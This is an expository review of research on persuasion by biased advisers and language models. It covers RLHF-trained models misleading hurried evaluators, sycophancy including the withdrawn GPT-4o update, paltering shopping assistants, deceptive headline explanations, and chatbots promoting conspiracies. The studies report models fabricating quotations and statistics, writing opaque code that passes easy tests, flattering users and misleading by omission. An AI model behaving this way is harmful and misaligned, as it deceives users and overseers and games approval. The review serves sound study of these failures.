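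Investors earned more for accurate estimates. A third of the advisers also earned more when the investor's estimate was accurate, a third when it was high, and a third when it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had. The stakes were low, since the payment was a chance of winning £3.75. An investor's chance was 1 minus the square of the error, so an estimate that was off by 20 percentage points still won 96 percent of the time.

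In one version, with 180 advisers and 180 investors, the advisers knew the true numbers. In another version of the same size, the advisers knew only what the investors knew, and the investors were aware of this. A perfectly rational investor in the second version would have ignored the adviser, who had no extra information.

The table shows how much higher or lower the estimates were than those of investors whose adviser was paid for accuracy.

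| | Adviser knew the truth | Adviser knew only the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser wanted a high estimate | +5.1 points | +4.0 points |
| Adviser wanted a low estimate | −6.4 points | −5.6 points |

These are modest shifts compared with the 19 points in the fund example, but they were almost as large when the advisers had no private knowledge. Interpretation alone can evidently persuade people. (Listening to somebody equally ignorant isn't always foolish, since a person who is bad at estimating may do well to take account of another person's estimate. But these investors knew that two advisers in three had a reason to mislead them.)

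The advisers behaved much like the commission-earning adviser with the fund. Barron and Fries illustrate the strategy with a company that changed executives after year 6, when its success rate fell from 66 to 50 percent. An adviser who wants a high estimate can move the change back to year 3, so that the current executive gets credit for more of the good years, and claim that the rate rose from 33 to 72 percent. In the experiment, advisers who wanted high estimates on average exaggerated the current rate and understated the old one, and those who wanted low estimates did the reverse. The old rate did not affect anyone's payment, so misstating it served only to make the story fit the data.

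Barron and Fries added a computer adviser to test whether fit itself persuades people. The investor received one story from a human and one from the computer, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that seemed more accurate about the current rate. For a given record, the computer always made the same claim about the current rate, but its other two numbers either fitted the record as well as possible or were random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the computer's numbers fitted well. This is good evidence that fit persuades people, because only those two numbers had changed.

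There is also evidence that fit is far from the only thing that persuades investors. Barron and Fries measure fit on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible story for that record, and estimate how strongly investors responded to differences. Their estimate implies that the best possible story would beat the worst possible one only about 80 percent of the time, whereas under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule it would always win. A separate comparison suggests that a bad explanation weakens a claim more than a good one strengthens it. Investors who saw the claim with the worst-fitting explanation ended up about three points further from it than those who saw the claim alone, while investors who saw it with the best-fitting explanation ended up less than one point closer.

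### Competition and disclosure

In one round of the experiment, the computer's story was exactly true, and investors still chose the human adviser's story 49 percent of the time. This shows that they couldn't recognize the true story as true, as the theory predicts when data depend so much on luck. The figure doesn't measure how often lies beat the truth, because a third of the human advisers were paid for the investor's accuracy, and all of them had seen the computer's story before writing their own.

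Competition improved the advisers' behaviour somewhat. When the computer's story fitted the data better, the human advisers also sent stories that fitted better, and advisers with a reason to mislead made less biased claims. But the computer's stories were never meant to mislead. The experiment didn't test two biased advisers against each other, so it doesn't show whether they would cancel out the data.

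Barron and Fries tested three ways of protecting investors, each with 90 investors and 90 advisers who knew the truth. They told investors what their adviser stood to gain, had investors write down their own account of the record before hearing from the adviser, or hid the record from the adviser. None brought investors' estimates closer to the truth on average. The average error was 15.3 points with biased advisers and no protection, and each measure changed it by less than one point.

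Disclosure failed on average because investors who knew about the bias distrusted honest and dishonest stories alike. About 30 percent of the biased advisers' stories were true, since people don't always lie when they have an incentive to. With disclosure, investors' error was about 1.6 points smaller when the adviser lied and 2.4 points larger when the adviser told the truth, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Investors who know an adviser's incentives can judge how much to trust the average story from such advisers, but that knowledge doesn't help them tell the true stories from the false ones.

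The failure of the third measure is harder to reconcile with the theory. If advisers persuade by tailoring their stories to the record, hiding the record from them should have helped. It may have failed because these advisers still knew the true numbers and could guess roughly what the record looked like. In 2025 the same researchers registered a follow-up, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, in which advisers know no more than investors do, and some investors get an explicit warning that their adviser may be biased.

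Disclosure was no more effective when the adviser was a chatbot. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two providers of the same index fund. Provider A charged 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, and provider B charged 6 units and 3 percent. For someone paying in 50 units each period, A is better whatever the market does, because 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 is more than 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. Above about 67 units, B is better. Without advice, 64 percent of people chose the better provider. Among people advised by a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote the worse one, the share was 34 percent. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice made no detectable difference.

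Everyone could see the fees, and one multiplication for each provider would have given the answer, so having all the facts doesn't protect people who don't know how to use them. The task didn't test persuasion by fit, though, because there was no past record to explain.

### Persuaders who disclose facts

Economists had an older and more hopeful theory of biased advice. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied persuaders who know facts that the listener doesn't. These persuaders can withhold facts but can't lie, because the listener can check whatever they disclose.

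Suppose a fund's fee is 1, 2 or 3 percent, and the seller can prove the figure or say nothing. A sceptical buyer assumes that a silent seller charges 3 percent. A seller who charges 1 or 2 percent will therefore prove it. Only the 3 percent seller has no reason to speak, so the buyer knows the fee in every case. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could disclose and what the seller wants. If the buyer is more trusting, a competitor can reveal the fee by proving that it is 3 percent. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't always protect a naive listener, but that it can when the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed.

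In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, opposed interests keep the receiver from learning anything. Their receivers are trusting, but this doesn't explain why the result differs from Milgrom and Roberts's, where rivals can help a trusting listener too. The results differ because the theories make different assumptions about what the listener already understands. Milgrom and Roberts's buyer knows what a 3 percent fee means and lacks only the figure, which a rival can produce. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver has all the figures but doesn't know what they mean. No document can prove an interpretation, and the receiver can test one only against the same record that the persuader fitted it to.

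For the same reason, supplying more facts can make matters worse. In *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, Jain (2023) considers an honest source of data whose audience also hears from a biased narrator and chooses between their models by how well each fits the data. The honest source has to weigh the benefit of precise information against the risk that the narrator will misinterpret it, and publishing everything can backfire.

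Many real claims combine checkable facts with interpretation. If the fund's adviser says that everything changed two years ago because a new manager arrived, a rival can look up the arrival date. The seven-year record can't settle whether the manager caused the two good years, though later results can test that interpretation. If the next two years are both failures and the adviser has to keep the original date, the adviser's story will fit the nine-year record only 0.7 times as well as a constant rate.

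## Assistants trained on the approval of hurried evaluators

The biased advisers in the investment experiment knew which way they wanted to push the investor, whereas a language model trained on human approval has no favoured answer. Wen and colleagues tested whether this training would still make people accept more of the model's wrong answers.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In the reading task, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a question with two possible answers, then picks one answer and argues for it. The wrong option is always the most tempting wrong answer from a longer list. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program to solve a puzzle. The program counts as correct only if it passes all of the puzzle's tests, 34 on average.

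Wen and colleagues started with two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the reading model against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' answers.

There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues first watched how people check programs. People wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the puzzle's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and nearly as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

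The evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which would take about fifteen minutes to read in full at an ordinary speed. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

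| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, while the false-positive rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

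These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an evaluator's approval was worth as evidence. If half the reading answers were right, approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 or 1.4 before training. Afterwards the ratio was about 1.05 with the Chatbot Arena reward and 0.7 with the other, which makes approval slight evidence that an answer was wrong. If 35 percent of the programs were right, the ratio for programming fell from 2.2 to 1.2. (The estimates are rough because the false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

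The evaluators hadn't become lazier. Readers used the full three minutes either way, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and the false-positive rate increased much less than it had with training on approval. Under this reward, the reading model's explanations became rather unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure.

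### How the wrong answers improved

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer. In one case it started by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, and the evaluator noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent. They still contained errors of cause and effect, but less obvious ones. Internal coherence had been a useful sign of truth mainly because the untrained model had trouble arguing coherently for wrong answers.

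The model also got better at supplying evidence. When asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, it wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. Before training, it argued loosely that publishers could find new uses for their subscription income. After training, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with figures for how many billions open access would add to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics, although a gain to the national economy wouldn't show that publishers would have more money.

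Some of the trained model's evidence was real but selectively quoted. In a story about robots called Belphins, the model argued that they were an alien race and quoted lines that seemed to fit. A reader with three minutes can confirm that a quotation is in the passage, but will probably not find the lines the model left out.

Training made the programs less simple. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic. In one comparison, the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the puzzle's tests, while the trained model's passed 26.8 percent. But the untrained model's program was neatly divided, so the evaluator could see where it went wrong, and it failed the first test the evaluator tried. The trained model's program was too hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on tests, and the program passed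 every one the evaluator tried. A judge who refused to approve unreadable code would have been safer here.

The evaluators wrote those tests after the model had written the program. This gave them little protection because people tend to write the same easy tests, and the model had been rewarded for passing easy tests. Evidence gathered after the explanation protects a judge only when the persuader can't guess what it will be. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which even experienced developers supervising AI coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

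### Whether the model could have known the answer

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard, innocent procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they reran the code for the reading task, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

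The code turned out to cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training, about a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. So the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, the reward model couldn't have recognized it, and training could improve only how the argument sounded.

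Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. They used a general reward of the Chatbot Arena kind. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. (Their training curves instead start at 36 percent and end at 70.) With the new model and prompts but the old shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

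Wen and colleagues replied that they made the reward flawed on purpose, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is a fair defence of using a reward model that can't check the passage, though the paper should have mentioned this limitation. The defence doesn't hold up well for hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. A developer who wanted correct answers wouldn't do that, so the original result is weak evidence about ordinary training.

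The original study is still good evidence about people. The false-positive rate of human evaluators who could look at the passage rose by more than 20 percentage points after a model with little access to the truth was rewarded for sounding right. The original study matches the earlier case of questions that are too hard for a model, and the rerun matches the case of questions it can answer. Commercial models presumably get both kinds of question, and their evaluators are also least able to check answers to the hardest ones.

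Chandna and colleagues also used no human evaluators and covered only one of the three set-ups, so their rerun didn't measure the most important quantity, which is how convincing the remaining 28 percent of wrong answers were. The false-positive rate can rise even when accuracy rises. They also define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. That definition excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported.

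For programming, Chandna and colleagues found milder problems. The training code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming training. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so their experiment can't show how much giving evaluators more time would have reduced the effect. The programmers had more time than the readers and could run the code. Their false-positive rate started lower than the readers' rate, but it also rose.

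### Assistants that had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that usually did have the relevant facts. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

In Liang and colleagues' main test, a shopping assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant sees a table of features. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as a certain kind of screen. The researchers varied what the table recorded about that feature for the cheapest product. They compared models before and after training for the user's immediate satisfaction.

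| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and an older Llama 2 model changed in much the same way. Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature for a product that had it as for one that lacked it. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. A customer who started at even odds should have been 88 percent confident in the untrained assistant's claim, but only 59 percent confident in the trained one's.

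The trained model hadn't simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also asked each model directly, in a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief *p*. Writing *y* for what the assistant told the customer (1 for yes, 0 for no), they define a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is near 0 when the claims follow the beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would, and near 1 when the claims have little to do with the beliefs. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The models' beliefs stayed comparatively accurate, but the customer was less likely to hear them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities are an imperfect measure of belief, but the table of false claims doesn't depend on them.

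More than 80 percent of the trained assistant's answers got the top satisfaction score of 5, which the paper reports as a 48 percent increase. (The paper doesn't make clear whether people gave these scores.) Four kinds of misleading language also became more common. The last column shows the estimated effect of each kind on the value of what the customer chose, and negative numbers mean worse choices.

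| Form | Definition | Increase after training | Effect on the customer's choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | 39.8% | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | −0.15 → 0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8% | −0.49 → −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 → −0.53 |

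Paltering increased the most and became the most harmful. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The table lists a HEPA filter for a $302 model but gives no filter type for a $268 model. The untrained assistant recommends the $302 model. The trained one recommends the $268 model using statements that are almost all true, saying that it "may meet your requirement" and that it has a cord, so there's no need to worry about battery life.

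The trained model used more hedges, such as the "may" in that answer, because a hedge let it recommend the product without making a false claim, even though deleting hedges had looked like the easiest way to hide its errors. After training, weasel words no longer had a detectable effect on customers' choices, so a customer who watched for them would have learned little.

The counts of misleading language are less reliable than the evidence of false claims about features. A language model did the labelling, and when Liang and colleagues asked 10 people to label each of 30 conversations, the people agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The model's labels matched the majority label 70 to 90 percent of the time.

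The shopping test also penalizes honesty unusually heavily, because the truthful answer often disappoints the customer, who can't check it. On a broader set of 2,400 conversations with 100 kinds of assistant, each form increased by only 8 to 10 percent, and by 4 to 10 percent on political questions. Training on a shopping task evidently made the models worse elsewhere too, but much less.

### Agreement with the user

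A model can also win approval by agreeing with whoever is rating it. People rate arguments much more highly when they already believe the conclusion, so their ratings will probably reward agreement even when nobody intends it. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training an assistant to score well on a model of those preferences sometimes made its answers less truthful. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

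Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that most of the evidence linking sycophancy to training was observational, and work out when training should increase it. In an idealized version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer *y* according to its reward *r*:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

where β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that endorses it to one that corrects it 73 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gives agreement a one-point lead. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, about 2.7. A model that used to endorse the false belief 30 percent of the time will now do so 54 percent of the time. A model that did so only 1 percent of the time will reach just 2.7 percent. A model that is already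 sure of the facts is therefore hard to corrupt in this way, at least with moderate training.

Training can make an assistant more sycophantic even when raters prefer corrections on average. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the tenth is charming enough to score 5. Agreeing answers average −0.4, and gentle training (β = 0.1) makes them slightly rarer. But at β = 1 the few charming ones outweigh the rest, and the odds of agreement rise fifteenfold. Strong optimization favours the best-scoring wrong answers, as the persuader with several candidates did, so a rater's typical performance can be a poor guide to what training will produce. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards commonly favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement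 from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training.

Newer models still show the problem, but more on some subjects than others. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38 percent of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, and called these two subjects exceptions. On such subjects there is often no fact that would show an agreeable answer to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more.

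### The update OpenAI withdrew

This happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

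The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback. This is a company's early account of its own error, and no experiment separated the effects of the changes. Still, Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of the laboratory evidence, accept that optimizing for user feedback has led models to mislead people in practice. They distinguish user feedback from that of paid annotators, who may be harder to flatter.

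Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. The trial couldn't show whether the model's answers had improved, because a model trained partly on users' approval will tend to get more of it either way.

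OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let testers' doubts block a release even when its metrics are good. That should help with flattery, which people can recognize once they look for it, but it may help less with a well-argued wrong answer. Developers normally catch a bad model by checking a few of its outputs themselves, and Wen and colleagues warn that they can be misled in the same way as the evaluators.

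## False explanations of headlines and trained political persuasion

Nobody told the approval-trained assistants to mislead people, but in other experiments researchers assigned language models a side to argue, right or wrong, and measured how much people's beliefs changed. These experiments can separate factors that approval training may change together, such as whether the reasons support the conclusion and how many facts the model cites.

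### A wrong verdict, with and without reasons

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, people saw feedback from an AI and could revise it. Of the participants, 289 saw only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other 300 also saw a reason. GPT-3, an early language model, had written the reasons by completing the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". About half of the feedback was wrong, which people learned only at the end. No separate group went without feedback, so the paper's "no feedback" figures are people's first ratings.

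The paper's regression gives these average ratings after the feedback.

| | Right verdict | Right verdict with a reason | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict itself changed belief more than the reason given for it. Compared with a right verdict, a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a reason to the wrong verdict moved belief another 0.25 points in the same direction in each case. (The paper's text gives 0.32 and −0.72, but these are interaction terms, which compare one effect with another.) The added effect was small, but it was enough to make people believe the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

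Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because ratings moved by 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. But the deceptive explanations may simply have had more room to change ratings, since someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't raise their rating much when the AI agrees.

People who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were generally a little less likely to believe false headlines about it, but that advantage almost vanished when GPT-3 gave reasons for believing the headlines. People who did well on a test of careful thinking weren't detectably better protected against these explanations either.

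The results were different for another 610 people who judged trivia statements. A wrong verdict moved their belief by 1.2 to 1.4 points, and adding reasons had no detectable further effect. Danry and colleagues suspect that people need less convincing when little is at stake. The trivia labels call for some caution, though, because the preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

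### Reasons that don't support the conclusion

Danry and colleagues labelled each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid one, the verdict has to be right if the reasons are true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. GPT-3's reason for calling it true was that the organization was launching a bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". This explanation is invalid because a bus tour could go ahead without any such event.

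Readers discounted invalid reasons only when GPT-3 called a false headline true. Average belief in those headlines was 2.58 with valid reasons and 2.35 with invalid ones. The lower figure is close to the 2.39 that a wrong verdict produced without any reason, so readers seem to have ignored the invalid reason and still trusted the verdict. When GPT-3 called a true headline false, average belief was nearly the same with valid reasons (2.48) as with invalid ones (2.46).

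The evidence for the discount is also fairly thin. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid reasons belonged to different headlines. One invalid reason was given for a story that Michelle Obama was filing for divorce after a "shocking revelation", which many readers would have doubted whatever the reason. The paper's text also limits this analysis to people who saw explanations, but its table includes everyone's ratings. A better test would pair the same headline with a valid reason and an invalid one.

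Even a reader who could spot every invalid argument would be badly protected, as one pair of explanations in the preprint shows. The headline, which was true, was that Biden had visited American troops in Poland. GPT-3's deceptive explanation was that Biden had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany who might go there. Its honest explanation was that Biden had been in Poland in March. The deceptive explanation is valid, since if Biden never visited troops in Poland, the headline must be false. The honest one is invalid, because Biden could have gone to Poland without seeing any troops. A reader who insisted on valid reasons would therefore have accepted the deceptive explanation and rejected the honest one.

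This is a general weakness of internal coherence as a defence. Validity concerns only the link between the reasons and the conclusion, and a persuader can always secure that link by inventing a stronger premise. The approval-trained reading model improved in much the same way when it stopped contradicting itself in its wrong answers. Checking the logic catches only careless persuaders, so somebody also has to check the premises.

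### Choosing the most persuasive reply

GPT-3 had no training in persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues deliberately made models more persuasive and measured what changed. Their experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

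The most effective training method worked much like the persuader in the earlier calculation, who picks the best of several candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models. A small Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger version of GPT-4o. Training of this kind increased persuasive effect by up to 51 percent.

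The same method added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained heavily. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. In the calculation, too, a persuader gained nothing from having five candidates that were variants of one another.

Prompting also made the model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including several based on psychological theories of persuasion. Telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views first both did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

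### Why many claims look like broad scope

The most persuasive models made the largest number of checkable factual claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions. They randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, so a prompt could also have affected persuasion by changing something else, such as the tone.

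More claims also meant a larger share of wrong ones. The table compares the average conversation with the 500 that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. The last two rows are rough estimates because they come from multiplying averages.

| | Average | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
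| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The pattern held within single models. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. It was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its claims were 12.5 percentage points less accurate. (An AI fact-checker with web search rated the claims, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with professionals' scores on a sample.) Models trained to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations were an exception, becoming more accurate but not detectably more persuasive.

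The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false ones had no detectable effect. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the most likely explanation is that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. That would be a problem for human judges, because it would mean that people can't tell true claims from false ones in conversation.

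A conclusion's scope is the share of the evidence that supports it, so a listener can't judge scope from the number of supporting facts alone. Suppose 100 known facts bear on a policy, 60 in favour and 40 against. A persuader on either side can easily present 22 true facts, so a listener who hears 22 can't tell which side has more. The listener will still naturally feel that the conclusion has broad scope, because the facts are specific and all point the same way. If the persuader can also make up facts, they can present 22 supporting claims even for a policy with only five true facts in its favour.

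A listener can't realistically check every claim. Twenty-two claims in a nine-minute conversation leave about 25 seconds for each, including time to read it and type a reply. But if 30 percent of the claims are wrong, a listener who looks up three at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one error. Checking a few claims therefore helps against a persuader who makes things up, but not against one who misleads by omission.

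### Persuasion that corrects people

In *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford calls these findings good news for human rationality, because evidence and argument, which ought to move people, persuaded them far better than any psychological trick did. He also expects whoever has the truth on their side to have the advantage in the long run, since a model that keeps inventing facts will lose people's trust and, with it, its power to persuade them.

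The best support for this view comes from conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers each explained their theory and their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with counterevidence aimed at those points. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false.

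The persuasion seems to have come from the facts. In follow-up experiments, *Just the Facts* (2026) tested various changes to the conversations. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Larger changes of mind were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or empathy.

So dense, specific evidence can bring people closer to the truth, and a rule of distrusting anyone who cites many facts would have kept these believers wrong. But the researchers had the model argue against false theories, and its claims were almost all accurate. The result can't show what would have happened if the model had argued for false theories instead. People also may not have learned to judge claims without the model's help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations build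 no lasting skill at telling true from false.

### The same method in the other direction

Some of the same researchers later tested whether AI can promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An AI fact-checker judged about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how participants' belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

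| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

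With either version of GPT-4o in the first two rows, the method spread false beliefs about as well as it corrected them, so being persuaded was almost no evidence that the model was right. The newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence, differed in whether they were better at spreading false beliefs or correcting them, but Claude, Gemini and Grok all changed people's beliefs a lot in both directions. Gemini's claims supporting the theories were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Claude raised belief more. The models differ in many other ways, but this fits the idea that listeners can't tell true claims from false ones.

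People even rated the case for the conspiracy more highly in the experiments with the first two versions. With safeguards removed, for instance, GPT-4o's arguments for the theories scored 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for its arguments against them, and people felt they had learned more that was new. (The paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments reports a small advantage for the arguments against, so this preference may not be general.)

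The instruction to use only accurate claims made a big difference, partly because the model often couldn't carry out the assignment. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it had to defend the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did defend the theory, it still raised belief 64 percent as much as the standard model had. It did so mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and checking claims one by one would have caught very little of this. The tactic, called paltering, had also increased in the approval-trained shopping assistant.

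GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such an instruction. When asked to promote the theories, it argued against them in most conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that is hard to use this way, though the other three companies evidently had not done so.

The truth did have some advantages. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. The newer models also affected what people said they would post on social media much more when arguing against a theory than when arguing for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than what they privately believe.

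On average, a second conversation correcting the false claims more than undid the effect of the first. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and fell to 10 percent after the correction.

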